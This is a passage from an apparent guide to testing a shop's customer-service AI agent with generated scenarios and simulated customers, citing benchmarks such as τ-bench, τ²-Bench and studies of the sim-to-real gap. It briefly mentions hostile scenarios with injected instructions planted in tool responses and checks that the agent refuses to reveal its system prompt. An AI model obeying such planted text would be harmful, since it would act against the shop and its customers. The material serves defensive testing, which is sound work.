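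The smaller set also repeats each pair less often. A vague customer wants an exchange in 60 conversations in the full set, but in as few as five in the pairwise set. If that pair causes a fault in one conversation out of 20, the chance of missing it is about 5% with 60 conversations and about 77% with five. The shop can recover some of the lost coverage by adding the three-way combinations it considers riskiest, such as those that could lead to a double refund.

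Hostile scenarios don't belong in this grid, because an attacker may use techniques that no list of customer behaviours contains.

### Generating scenarios automatically

Writing hundreds of scenarios by hand takes a long time, so many builders have a model draft them. *Agent Seer* (2026) gives the model descriptions of the tools and also has a model invent what the tools return, so it doesn't need a live system. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also provides the system prompt. Some of the requests it generates leave out necessary details, so the agent has to ask for them or infer them. It then creates hostile versions by changing the tools' responses, much like the shop's planted gift message.

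*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the business-software company SAP, builds test scenarios from the policy document, the tools and the database. A model extracts rules from the policy and keeps the five most important. The method then considers every subset of those rules, from none to all five, as the rules one scenario could challenge. This gives at most 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and a model removes those that contradict themselves. A second model searches the database for records that fit the chosen subset, and a third step writes the customer's request and the expected response. In one test, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle for a hoodie. The agent must verify the customer's identity and then refuse, because the policy doesn't allow exchanges between different types of product.

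The limit of five rules keeps the number of scenarios manageable, since each extra rule doubles the number of subsets and ten rules would give 1,024. But a rule that the model doesn't select as important may never get a test, so the shop should check which rules the model left out.

Anand and colleagues try to catch misread policies by having a model interpret each passage twice. The model writes rules for scoring transcripts and, separately, a formal description of when each tool may run and what it changes. A solver (a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas) then looks for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which the two conflict, such as a sequence that passes all the scoring rules but is forbidden by the formal description. A model proposes a repair and the solver searches again, for up to five rounds.

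This process produced 703 test cases from six manuals, the longest of which had 16,644 words, and 285 cases made it into the final set. Most of the others had unresolved disagreements, though they weren't necessarily wrong. Anand and colleagues read every case that passed, removed only a few, and found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both versions. That is encouraging, but the same model wrote both versions, and the solver can't detect an error they share.

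### Common faults in generated scenarios

Some generated tasks are impossible. If a scenario gives an order number that isn't in the test database, the agent can't find the order and seems to fail. Abichandani and colleagues check that the records exist and that the tools allow the correct response. When they tried an older generator on a set of device-management tasks, it yielded only one usable run, probably because most of its tasks were infeasible or invalid.

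Another remedy is to keep only scenarios that a strong model can complete. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) cut 1,800 generated scenarios to 500 for which GPT-5.5 could successfully produce a conversation. This removes impossible tasks but may also remove difficult ones that a good agent should handle, leaving the tests too easy. For its most important scenarios, the shop could instead have an employee make the correct tool calls on the test database and confirm that the success test accepts the result.

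Misread policies are harder to notice because they can make a faulty agent pass. If the model writing a test takes "30 days from delivery" to mean 30 days from purchase, its test will pass an agent that refuses valid refunds. Abichandani and colleagues had people review 20 runs that their automated scoring had marked as successful. Only six of ten airline runs and four of ten device-management runs were correct. The others had wrong success tests, missing details or errors by the judge. The sample is small, but it shows that a team should read some passing runs as well as failed ones.

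A success test can also be too strict. The people checking *GuardianAgentBench* encountered scenarios that the agent could complete in several equally valid ways, and Anand and colleagues removed some tests that required exact wording in a tool call. The shop's rules should therefore require two calls to happen in a particular order only if the policy does.

Finally, a model given too little information about the application will write generic tests. *Supporting software engineering tasks with agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary software, where scenarios tend to be too general when the generator has no description of what the software does. A generator told only that the shop has a "customer-service chatbot" might write attacks that try to move money between bank accounts. The refund agent will pass them all because it has no tool for transferring money, and its overall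 score will rise even though nobody has tested its refunds. The team can prevent this by requiring each generated attack to name a threat from its list and the tool or reply that would cause the harm.

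## Building simulated users and running the conversations

Once the shop has its scenarios, it needs a way to simulate the customer. It can write a fixed script, replay conversations with real customers, or have a language model play the customer.

### Scripts, replays and simulated users

A script is a fixed list of customer messages. It costs almost nothing to run and gives every version of the agent the same input, so it suits short checks, such as whether the agent refuses to reveal its system prompt. A replay sends the agent the customer's messages from a recorded conversation. Recordings contain spelling mistakes and odd requests that nobody at the shop would have thought to write.

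Both stop making sense when the agent departs from the expected conversation. Suppose last month's agent asked a customer whether the refund was for the kettle or the toaster, and the customer wrote "the first one". This month's agent asks for the order number instead. The replay still sends "the first one", because the recording contains no answer to the new question. The agent may then fail the test even though its question was reasonable. Replays work better for testing one reply at a time. The testing software gives the agent a recorded conversation up to some point and checks only its next message or tool call. This can show whether the agent looks up an order before promising a refund, but not whether it would recover from a mistake three messages later.

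A simulated user can answer the new question. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) add that a language model words the same request differently in each run, so a builder can check whether the agent handles the variations consistently. But a simulated user can make mistakes, which the builder has to separate from the agent's. The shop will probably want scripts for quick checks after each change, replays to test the agent on real customers' wording, and simulated users to test it in whole conversations.

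### The τ-bench protocol

τ-bench, from the customer-service AI company Sierra, set the standard design for these tests. It contains 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The shop's database holds 500 invented customers and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a policy document and 15 tools, and can see the database only through the tools. The simulated user gets a hidden instruction and sees only the agent's messages, not its tool calls.

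In one task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. In her instructions, Mei is in debt, sad and very brief. If she has to choose, she prefers whatever saves the most money, and she wants to know how much each option would save. The agent has to find out what she wants, explain the restriction and work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.

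The conversation continues until the simulated user writes a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. A program then compares the final database with the one that the correct tool calls would produce. It also checks whether the agent's messages contain the required information, which here means both amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

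This scoring works only if each task has one correct final state, so the instruction has to settle every choice that affects the database. If it didn't say which card should receive a refund, the simulated user might pick a different one in each run, and a correct agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction after trial runs until they saw no more ambiguities. Even so, typos or ambiguities in the instructions caused 4 of the 40 failures in a sample of 115 runs. In October 2026, Yano, Hirako and colleagues published *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark. Others had revised the benchmark by then, but Yano, Hirako and colleagues found that about 10% of the shop and airline tasks were still impossible or had no single right answer.

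The final check also can't catch a skipped step, such as returning the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm, so the shop still needs its rules about required steps.

Because a company's agent has to handle the same request correctly every time, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if the shop's agent handles the cracked kettle correctly in four runs out of five, its estimated chance of succeeding three times in a row is C(4, 3) / C(5, 3) = 4/10, or 40%. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

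### Customers who have to do something themselves

Some customers have to do things that the agent can't do for them, such as restarting a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose simulated customers have their own tools for operating a software model of a phone. In one task, the phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can look up the customer's account but can't touch the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the settings. The simulated customer calls a tool, reads the result and reports it. The agent passes if the phone has a signal at the end.

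This arrangement leaves the simulated customer less to make up, because ordinary software determines what the phone shows. It also tests whether the agent can guide someone. GPT-4.1 completed 18 percentage points fewer tasks when it had to work through a customer than when it controlled every tool itself, and o4-mini completed 25 points fewer. Newer models complete most of these tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 99.4% of the telephone tasks in J-tau, 90.7% of the airline tasks and 84.5% of the shop tasks.

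Small builders can afford this method. In 2025, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the customer, one conversation cost about 15 cents, and running every task in all three settings once cost about $40.

### What a simulated user's instructions contain

Each simulated user in τ²-Bench gets a scenario and a set of general guidelines that are the same in every task. The guidelines tell the model to write one message at a time in its own words, to give each fact only when the agent asks for it, and to treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown. They also define three signals for ending the conversation: the user has reached the goal, the agent has transferred the user to someone else, or the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue. The last signal shows the builder a gap in the scenario that the model might otherwise fill with an invented answer.

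For the Spanish-speaking customer with the unwanted kettle, the shop could write this scenario:

| Part | Instruction to the simulated user |
|---|---|
| Reason for contact | You want a refund for a kettle because you no longer need it |
| Known facts | Your name and email address; the kettle cost $39.90 and arrived nine days ago |
| Unknown facts | You don't know the order number |
| Choices | Refuse an exchange; take the refund only on the card you paid with; keep the toaster |
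| Manner | Write short messages in Spanish, and at first say only that you want your money back |
| Ending | Stop when the agent says that it has paid the refund or finally refuses; don't stop just because you have agreed to something |

Specifying what a simulated user will choose in each situation usually takes the most work. One customer in τ²-Bench asks when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the agent can't cancel one item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026), a test of voice agents, gives each simulated caller a decision tree that settles such choices in advance.

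The simulated user's instructions shouldn't reveal the correct outcome. A simulated customer that knows a 30-day limit has passed may give up after one refusal, whereas a real customer might argue.

### Making users difficult

The simplest way to make a simulated user difficult is to describe a difficult person. In τ²-Bench, the hard persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, interrupts with anxious questions, and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. The easy persona is a patient office administrator who knows the basic settings. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. They did no better with customers who had no persona than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse. However, Barres and colleagues randomly assigned each task only one persona or none, so the tasks may explain some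 of the difference. To measure the effect of confusion, the shop should run the same scenario with both a confused and a confident customer.

A description alone may not make the conversation much harder. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, compared simulated users that only had instructions to be difficult with ones that also had extra software modules, most of them calls to a language model. They modelled four behaviours:

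- **Requests for unavailable services:** a module adds three requests that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
- **Tangents:** a module adds small talk or unrelated questions to the customer's messages. If the agent ignores them, another module adds a complaint.
- **Impatience:** the customer may get angry when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the facts but hasn't finished. The chance of an outburst rises each time, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
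- **Incomplete messages:** a module shortens a request to something like "Book train, 2", or cuts it off partway through.

Another module tracks which facts the customer has given. If a message is cut off, the module counts any facts in the missing part as not given, and it doesn't let the customer leave until the agent has everything it needs. A further check keeps the customer there while the agent still has to act or is waiting for confirmation. Without these precautions, a difficult customer could make the task impossible.

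Shim and colleagues tested pairs of behaviours on 89 travel-booking scenarios, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent completed the booking.

| Customer's behaviour | Instructions only | With modules |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Incomplete messages and unavailable services | 90.4% | 78.1% |
| Incomplete messages and impatience | 92.4% | 80.1% |
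| Incomplete messages and tangents | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| Impatience and tangents | 90.2% | 82.9% |
| Impatience and unavailable services | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| Tangents and unavailable services | 84.6% | 86.0% |

On average, the difficult pairs lowered success by about 5 points with instructions alone and about 12 points with the modules. A likely reason is that a model given only a description decides for itself when to be difficult, and still tends to write clear, complete messages. The table fits this explanation, since the modules made the most difference in the pairs with incomplete messages, which a fluent model rarely writes unprompted. They made little difference when the customer asked for unavailable services and was also impatient or went off on tangents, perhaps because a model can easily follow an instruction to ask for something extra.

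The lower success rates didn't come from missing facts, because both kinds of simulated user conveyed everything necessary on the first attempt in about 89–99% of conversations, and Shim and colleagues reran the rest. Nine people compared the two kinds and preferred the version with modules about 70% of the time, but they didn't compare either with real customers.

When Shim and colleagues tested the behaviours one at a time on five models, tangents lowered the success rate most, by an average of 29.1% of its usual value. Impatience lowered it less but made agents apologise far more often, which used up some of their 30 permitted steps. The models were mostly small or older, so the figures may not apply to the shop's agent. Still, the results show why simulating only cooperative customers isn't enough. A small model trained only on conversations with cooperative customers succeeded with 91.6%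 of such customers but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to its training raised its success rate with the latter group to 85.7%.

### Voice agents

A simulated caller also needs a voice, an accent, background noise and a rule for when to interrupt. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) provides such callers for the three τ²-Bench settings. A language model writes the words, speech software reads them aloud, and the test adds traffic noise, coughs and dropped sound. While the agent talks, another model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt.

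GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The three voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions. The difficulties varied by system. In the shop tasks, accents cut the success rate of xAI's agent from 48% to 30%, but cut Google's only from 45% to 44%. Agents often failed at the start because they misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer voice agents in August on different tasks, including banking and insurance calls, and the best agent completed 49%.

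For *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues at Veris AI used their company's platform to run 4,200 calls in September to 14 voice agents for an electricity company. Across all agents, a television in the background reduced the completion rate from 38.7% to 8.6%, because some agents answered the broadcast or stopped talking when they heard it. Agents completed 30.4% of calls from angry customers and 27.8% from calm ones, but the two groups had different tasks, so this doesn't show that anger helps. Agents also transferred 7.6% of angry callers to a person, compared with 4.1% of calm ones, although none of the tasks required a transfer.

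The simulated callers were poor judges of success. Of the 2,072 calls they ended believing they had reached their goal, 54.2% had failed. A caller hears the agent say it has recorded a payment but can't see whether it did. The shop therefore shouldn't count a satisfied simulated customer as evidence that the agent paid the right refund.

### The simulated user's own errors

Simulated users make several kinds of mistake:

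- **Inventing facts:** the customer names a payment method or order status that isn't in the instructions.
- **Revealing facts too soon:** the customer gives the order number, the date and the reason in the first message, so the agent never has to ask for them.
- **Abandoning the goal:** one airline customer in τ²-Bench was supposed to ask for a human agent if a flight was unavailable, but agreed to let the agent look for other flights.
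- **Leaving too early:** the customer confirms a change to an order and ends the conversation before the agent can make it.
- **Slipping into the agent's role:** developers train most language models as assistants, so a simulated customer may start offering help or explaining the policy. In a related error, some of Meyer and colleagues' callers supplied figures that they should have asked the agent for.

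These mistakes can lower the score, as when a customer leaves too early, or raise it, as when one reveals too much.

Many mistakes by simulated users don't affect the result, so it helps to count the serious ones separately. For τ²-Bench, two people checked every message from the simulated users in a sample of conversations. They found errors in 40% of the shop conversations and errors that prevented the agent from completing the task in 12%. The figures for the airline were 47% and 13%. Those for the telephone company were lower, at 16% and 6%, probably because the phone software limited what the simulated users could do and report.

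Yano and colleagues used this distinction to choose a model to simulate the customers in J-tau. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review the simulated customers' messages and label each error by type and severity. The table shows the results when GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, played the agent.

| Model playing the customer | Conversations with any error | Conversations with an error that affected the result |
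|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.3% | 49.3% |

Qwen3.5 made errors in fewer conversations than the older Qwen3 but distorted slightly more results, so the number of conversations with errors is a poor guide on its own. Yano and colleagues chose GLM-5.2, which had the lowest rates on both measures with each of three agents. GLM-5.2 didn't seem to favour an agent that ran on the same model. The exact percentages depend on the judge.

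Even the best candidate affected the scores a great deal. With GLM-5.2 in both roles, 63 of 342 runs of the shop tasks failed. The judge attributed 23 failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the test itself. The agent therefore scored 81.6%, although the judge attributed a failure to it in fewer than 7% of runs. With a weaker agent, gpt-oss-120b, the judge attributed 61 of 83 failures to the agent and only 15 to the customer. As an agent improves, the simulated user's mistakes can cause most of the remaining failures. A builder who looks only at the score may then try to fix faults that the agent doesn't have.

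Most of the simulated customer's serious errors in J-tau came from ending the conversation too early. When Yano and colleagues wrote the customer's general guidelines in English and told it to converse in Japanese, the failures it caused fell from 36 to 12. The shop could try the same with its simulated customers who speak Spanish and Chinese.

A simulated user can also follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated callers are more patient than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) both compare simulated users with real people.

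### Discarding and rerunning conversations

Builders need a rule for conversations that the simulated user has spoiled. Bogavelli and colleagues check every conversation before scoring it and rerun those that fail the check. In a test of four voice agents, 12.0% of runs had to be rerun, almost always because the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions. Rerunning gives every scenario the same number of valid runs, which makes pass^k easier to calculate.

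Meyer and colleagues instead removed 402 spoiled calls out of 4,200 without replacing them: 305 because of the simulated caller, 60 because the scoring was wrong and 37 because the platform had lost the session. Because only 36 of the excluded calls had passed, removing them raised the overall completion rate from 27.2% to 29.1%. Bhosale and colleagues rerun conversations only after technical failures. They measure how well the simulated user kept to its goal but don't let this affect the agent's score.

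The shop should apply the same rule to passes and failures, whichever rule it chooses. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs pass, and that the simulated customer spoiled 10 passes and 15 failures. Removing only the spoiled failures gives a success rate of 60/85, or 71%. Removing all the spoiled runs gives 50/75, or 67%. The first figure is too high because it includes the 10 passes in which the customer made the task too easy.

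The rule also mustn't discard runs that failed because of the agent. The original τ-bench software retried a run when the agent sent an empty or malformed reply, and left the run out of the score if the problem persisted. Yano and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, therefore scored 93.3% on the airline tasks even though half of its runs had ended in empty replies. When they counted those runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%.

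It can be hard to tell whether the agent or the simulated customer is at fault. If the shop's agent gives a confusing answer and the simulated customer then loses track of its goal, a real customer might have done the same. Discarding every such conversation would hide a weakness in the agent. The shop should have someone read a sample of the discarded transcripts, and should report the success rate both with and without the discarded conversations. If one scenario keeps producing spoiled conversations, its instructions probably need rewriting.

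## Checking simulated users against real people

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's test results with simulated customers and its results with real ones. Researchers measure it by having people play the same customers with the same agent and comparing the results.

### 451 people and 31 simulated users

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 US residents online to play the customers in τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks. Three people attempted each task, producing 495 conversations. Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with the agent and then filled in a survey. Thirty-one language models also played the customer in every task. The agent always ran on GPT-5.2.

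The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real users. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models as simulated users, up to 77.8%, and fewer with four small models trained specially to imitate people or play characters. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the small models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

The comparison used four measures of behaviour:

- **Communication style:** 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, against 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Only 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite expression, against 49.0% of GPT-4o's.
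- **Information pattern:** this covers how much the customer reveals at once. When the agent asked one participant for a name and postcode, the reply was "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight.
- **Clarification:** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%.
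- **Reaction to errors:** when the agent opened the wrong booking, one participant just repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do.

The last measure is the least reliable because the software counted expressions such as "useless" and "on second thought" in all the customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

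### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their results into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI). For each feature of behaviour, they compared the simulated users' average, M, with the human average, H:

similarity = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

A feature scores 100 when the simulated and human averages are identical. For short messages, GPT-4o averages 1.0% and humans average 29.0%, so the similarity score is 2 × 1.0 / 30.0 × 100 = 6.7. Each of the four overall scores, D1 to D4, is the average similarity across the features in one measure.

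The index has two more parts. Eval shows how closely a model's survey answers match people's. The expected calibration error (ECE) shows whether the agent succeeds equally often with simulated and real customers at each level of difficulty:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

Here n_b of the N tasks are at difficulty level b, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. Suppose half of a shop's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent completes 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones with simulated customers, but 80% and 40% with people. The agent's average success rate is 60% in both cases, but the ECE is 0.10 because errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

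The index is the average of the six parts:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval] / 6

| Customer | Style (D1) | Information (D2) | Clarification (D3) | Errors (D4) | Survey (Eval) | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
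| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, scoring 76.0 to their 92.7. Most of the gap came from its style and survey answers. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

A model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved less like a person than most of the models, but its calibration error was as low as that between groups of people. A builder might therefore choose one model to estimate a success rate and another to see how the agent handles curt customers. The behaviour scores also compare averages, so a set of mildly polite simulated customers could score well against a real population in which half are effusive and half are rude.

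### When people and the checker disagree

People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's checker marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. They rated efficiency and overall performance almost the same in both sets of conversations.

This doesn't show that the checker was usually wrong, because a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the policy or believe the agent's false claim to have paid one. A correct refusal can also leave a customer dissatisfied. Of the conversations in which participants reported that the agent had clearly explained a policy that prevented it from helping, 81% passed. But τ-bench has some faulty tasks, so people were probably right in some of the disputed cases. A shop should use its checker to check whether the agent paid the correct refund, and ask people whether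 they understood the explanation.

Simulated customers can't replace people for rating the agent. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%.

### Results by difficulty, dialect, age and country

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues studied whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others. They first ran all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 could mistake the nearly 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

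They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose tasks, they ran the shop tests five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks at each possible success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Each person attempted four of these 18 tasks.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants. The simulated average was 50% because of how the researchers had picked the tasks. The calibration error was much larger than this difference, at 15.1 points. It was calculated with the same kind of formula as the User-Sim Index, with six levels weighted by the number of human conversations. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and only 39.0% on tasks with a 60% simulated success rate.

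The selection method explains part of the first result. A task with a true success rate of 15% still has a 44% chance of failing five times in a row (0.85⁵), which would put it in the 0% group. Any error in an estimate of 0% makes it too low. Seshadri and colleagues could have avoided this bias by running new simulated conversations after choosing the tasks. Selection may not explain the whole difference, since a task with a true rate of 30.8% would fail five times in a row only about 16% of the time.

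The next table shows the results by group. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| Group | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SAE | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, SAE | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, SAE | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
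| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, AAVE | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of SAE speakers' tasks and 39.4% of AAVE speakers' tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 percentage points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people instead of about 40. The differences between countries weren't statistically significant. Because race and dialect coincided in the US sample, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups.

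A simulated score of 50% was therefore almost exactly right for SAE speakers on average but about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. A builder who saw only the simulated score would not know that the agent served AAVE speakers much worse.

The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The people more often misunderstood something or left out part of the request. Some of these mistakes probably came from the role-play, since a participant can misread an instruction that a real customer would never need.

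### What both studies support

The two studies appear to disagree. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make an agent's work too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues found that they understate its success on the hardest tasks. Their designs differ in several ways:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 165, from a shop and an airline | 18, from a shop, spread evenly over six difficulty levels |
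| People | 451 US residents, 89% with English as their main language | About 40 in most of nine groups, from four countries |
| Simulated customers compared with people | 31 models | GPT-4o |
| How they set difficulty | Average success across all the simulated customers | The same five runs that they compared with people |

The findings are compatible because a simulated customer can be too easy on average but too hard in particular tasks. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, average success was also 4.8 points higher with simulated users than with US participants. The evidence that simulation overstates average success is stronger than the evidence that it understates success on hard tasks, which comes from a biased selection of three tasks.

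Simulated customers were too polite in both studies. In Seshadri and colleagues' conversations, 39.2% of the simulated customers' messages contained polite expressions, compared with 19.9% of people's. In both studies, the size of the error in simulated scores also depended on who played the customer, so a builder can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

### Repairing simulated users with instructions

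Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated customers behave more like people by giving them a persona prompt. In 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini as the customer, they instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share showing emotion halved. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt with one model, so it doesn't show that prompting can't work, but it does show that a plausible list of human traits isn't enough.

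Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling the simulated customer to use polite expressions only once or twice in a conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers. When they instead gave simulated customers a typical name and a city from each country, the error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. A builder should therefore check changes like these separately for each large group of customers.

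### Evolved personas

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues used real conversations to search for better instructions, as they describe in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026). Their method, Persona Policies, evolves a short program that writes personas. The search repeats four steps:

1. The program asks a language model for several different personas for a task, such as a distracted commuter or someone worried about privacy. It expands each one into detailed instructions, such as to answer only one question at a time.
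2. Simulated customers with these personas talk to the agent.
3. Software measures 19 features of each conversation, including message length and politeness, and scores the set of personas.
4. One model writes a critique of the best and worst conversations, and another uses it to edit the program. The search keeps several good but different versions.

The score has two parts. A classifier, trained to tell real customers from the benchmark's default simulated ones, estimates the probability that each conversation came from a person. The second part, coverage, rewards personas that spread across the range of human behaviour. For each real conversation, the software measures the distance to the most similar simulated one, and then does the same in the other direction. It averages the distances in each direction and adds the two averages to get an error, E:

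coverage = 1 − E / (2d), with a minimum of 0

Here d is the average distance between pairs of real conversations. Without this part, the search could keep producing one convincing type of customer. In shop tasks with Qwen3-Next as the customer, coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.60, about the same as for small groups of real people (0.61). The average probability of being human rose from 0.11 to 0.78, compared with 0.95 for people.

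These scores aren't independent of the search's target, because Chopra and colleagues adapted the 19 features from Zhou and colleagues' four measures and, for the shop and airline, used the same 495 human conversations as their reference. They tested the result on tasks held back from the search, so the program hadn't simply memorised the conversations. But a higher score on D1 to D4 mainly shows that the search succeeded in optimising its target.

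Sixteen raters read 87 shop conversations without knowing whether the customer was real or simulated. They judged the evolved customers human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% and the default simulated customers 46.5%. The search never used these ratings, so they are good evidence that the evolved customers read like people. They don't show that an agent succeeds equally often with evolved customers and real people, which must be true for the simulated success rate to be accurate.

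Chopra and colleagues also trained two versions of an agent, one on conversations with default simulated customers and one on a mixture that included evolved ones. In 239 live chats, 36 people completed 29.5% of their tasks with the first agent and 36.4% with the second. The share of chats with unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. With about 120 chats per agent, a simple calculation suggests that the second agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 points lower than the first's to 19 points higher. The participants also saw cards suggesting what their character might feel or ask for next, so their behaviour wasn't entirely their own.

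### Models trained to imitate users

Another approach replaces the role-playing assistant with a model trained to write users' messages. For *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. Given the conversation so far and a summary of the user's aim, the model learned to predict the user's next message or the end of the conversation.

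GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, scored 74.6% on a set of maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. No people attempted the tasks for comparison, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. UserLM-8b also often made demands that weren't in its instructions, such as a particular name for a function. In a shop test, an invented demand to return a second item could make a correct agent fail. Such demands may be one reason UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. In some of the index's test conversations, it introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

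Later projects changed what the model learns to imitate. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when a judge found its message as likely as the real one to have come from a given user. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer the user's beliefs and emotions before writing a reply. Its replies came closest to those of real users in a study with 111 people. Yet a version of HumanLM trained on opinions scored 46.9 on the User-Sim Index, the lowest of all 31 models, so skill at imitating people in one setting may not transfer to another.

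The best evidence that imitating real users helps comes from training assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare them. People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

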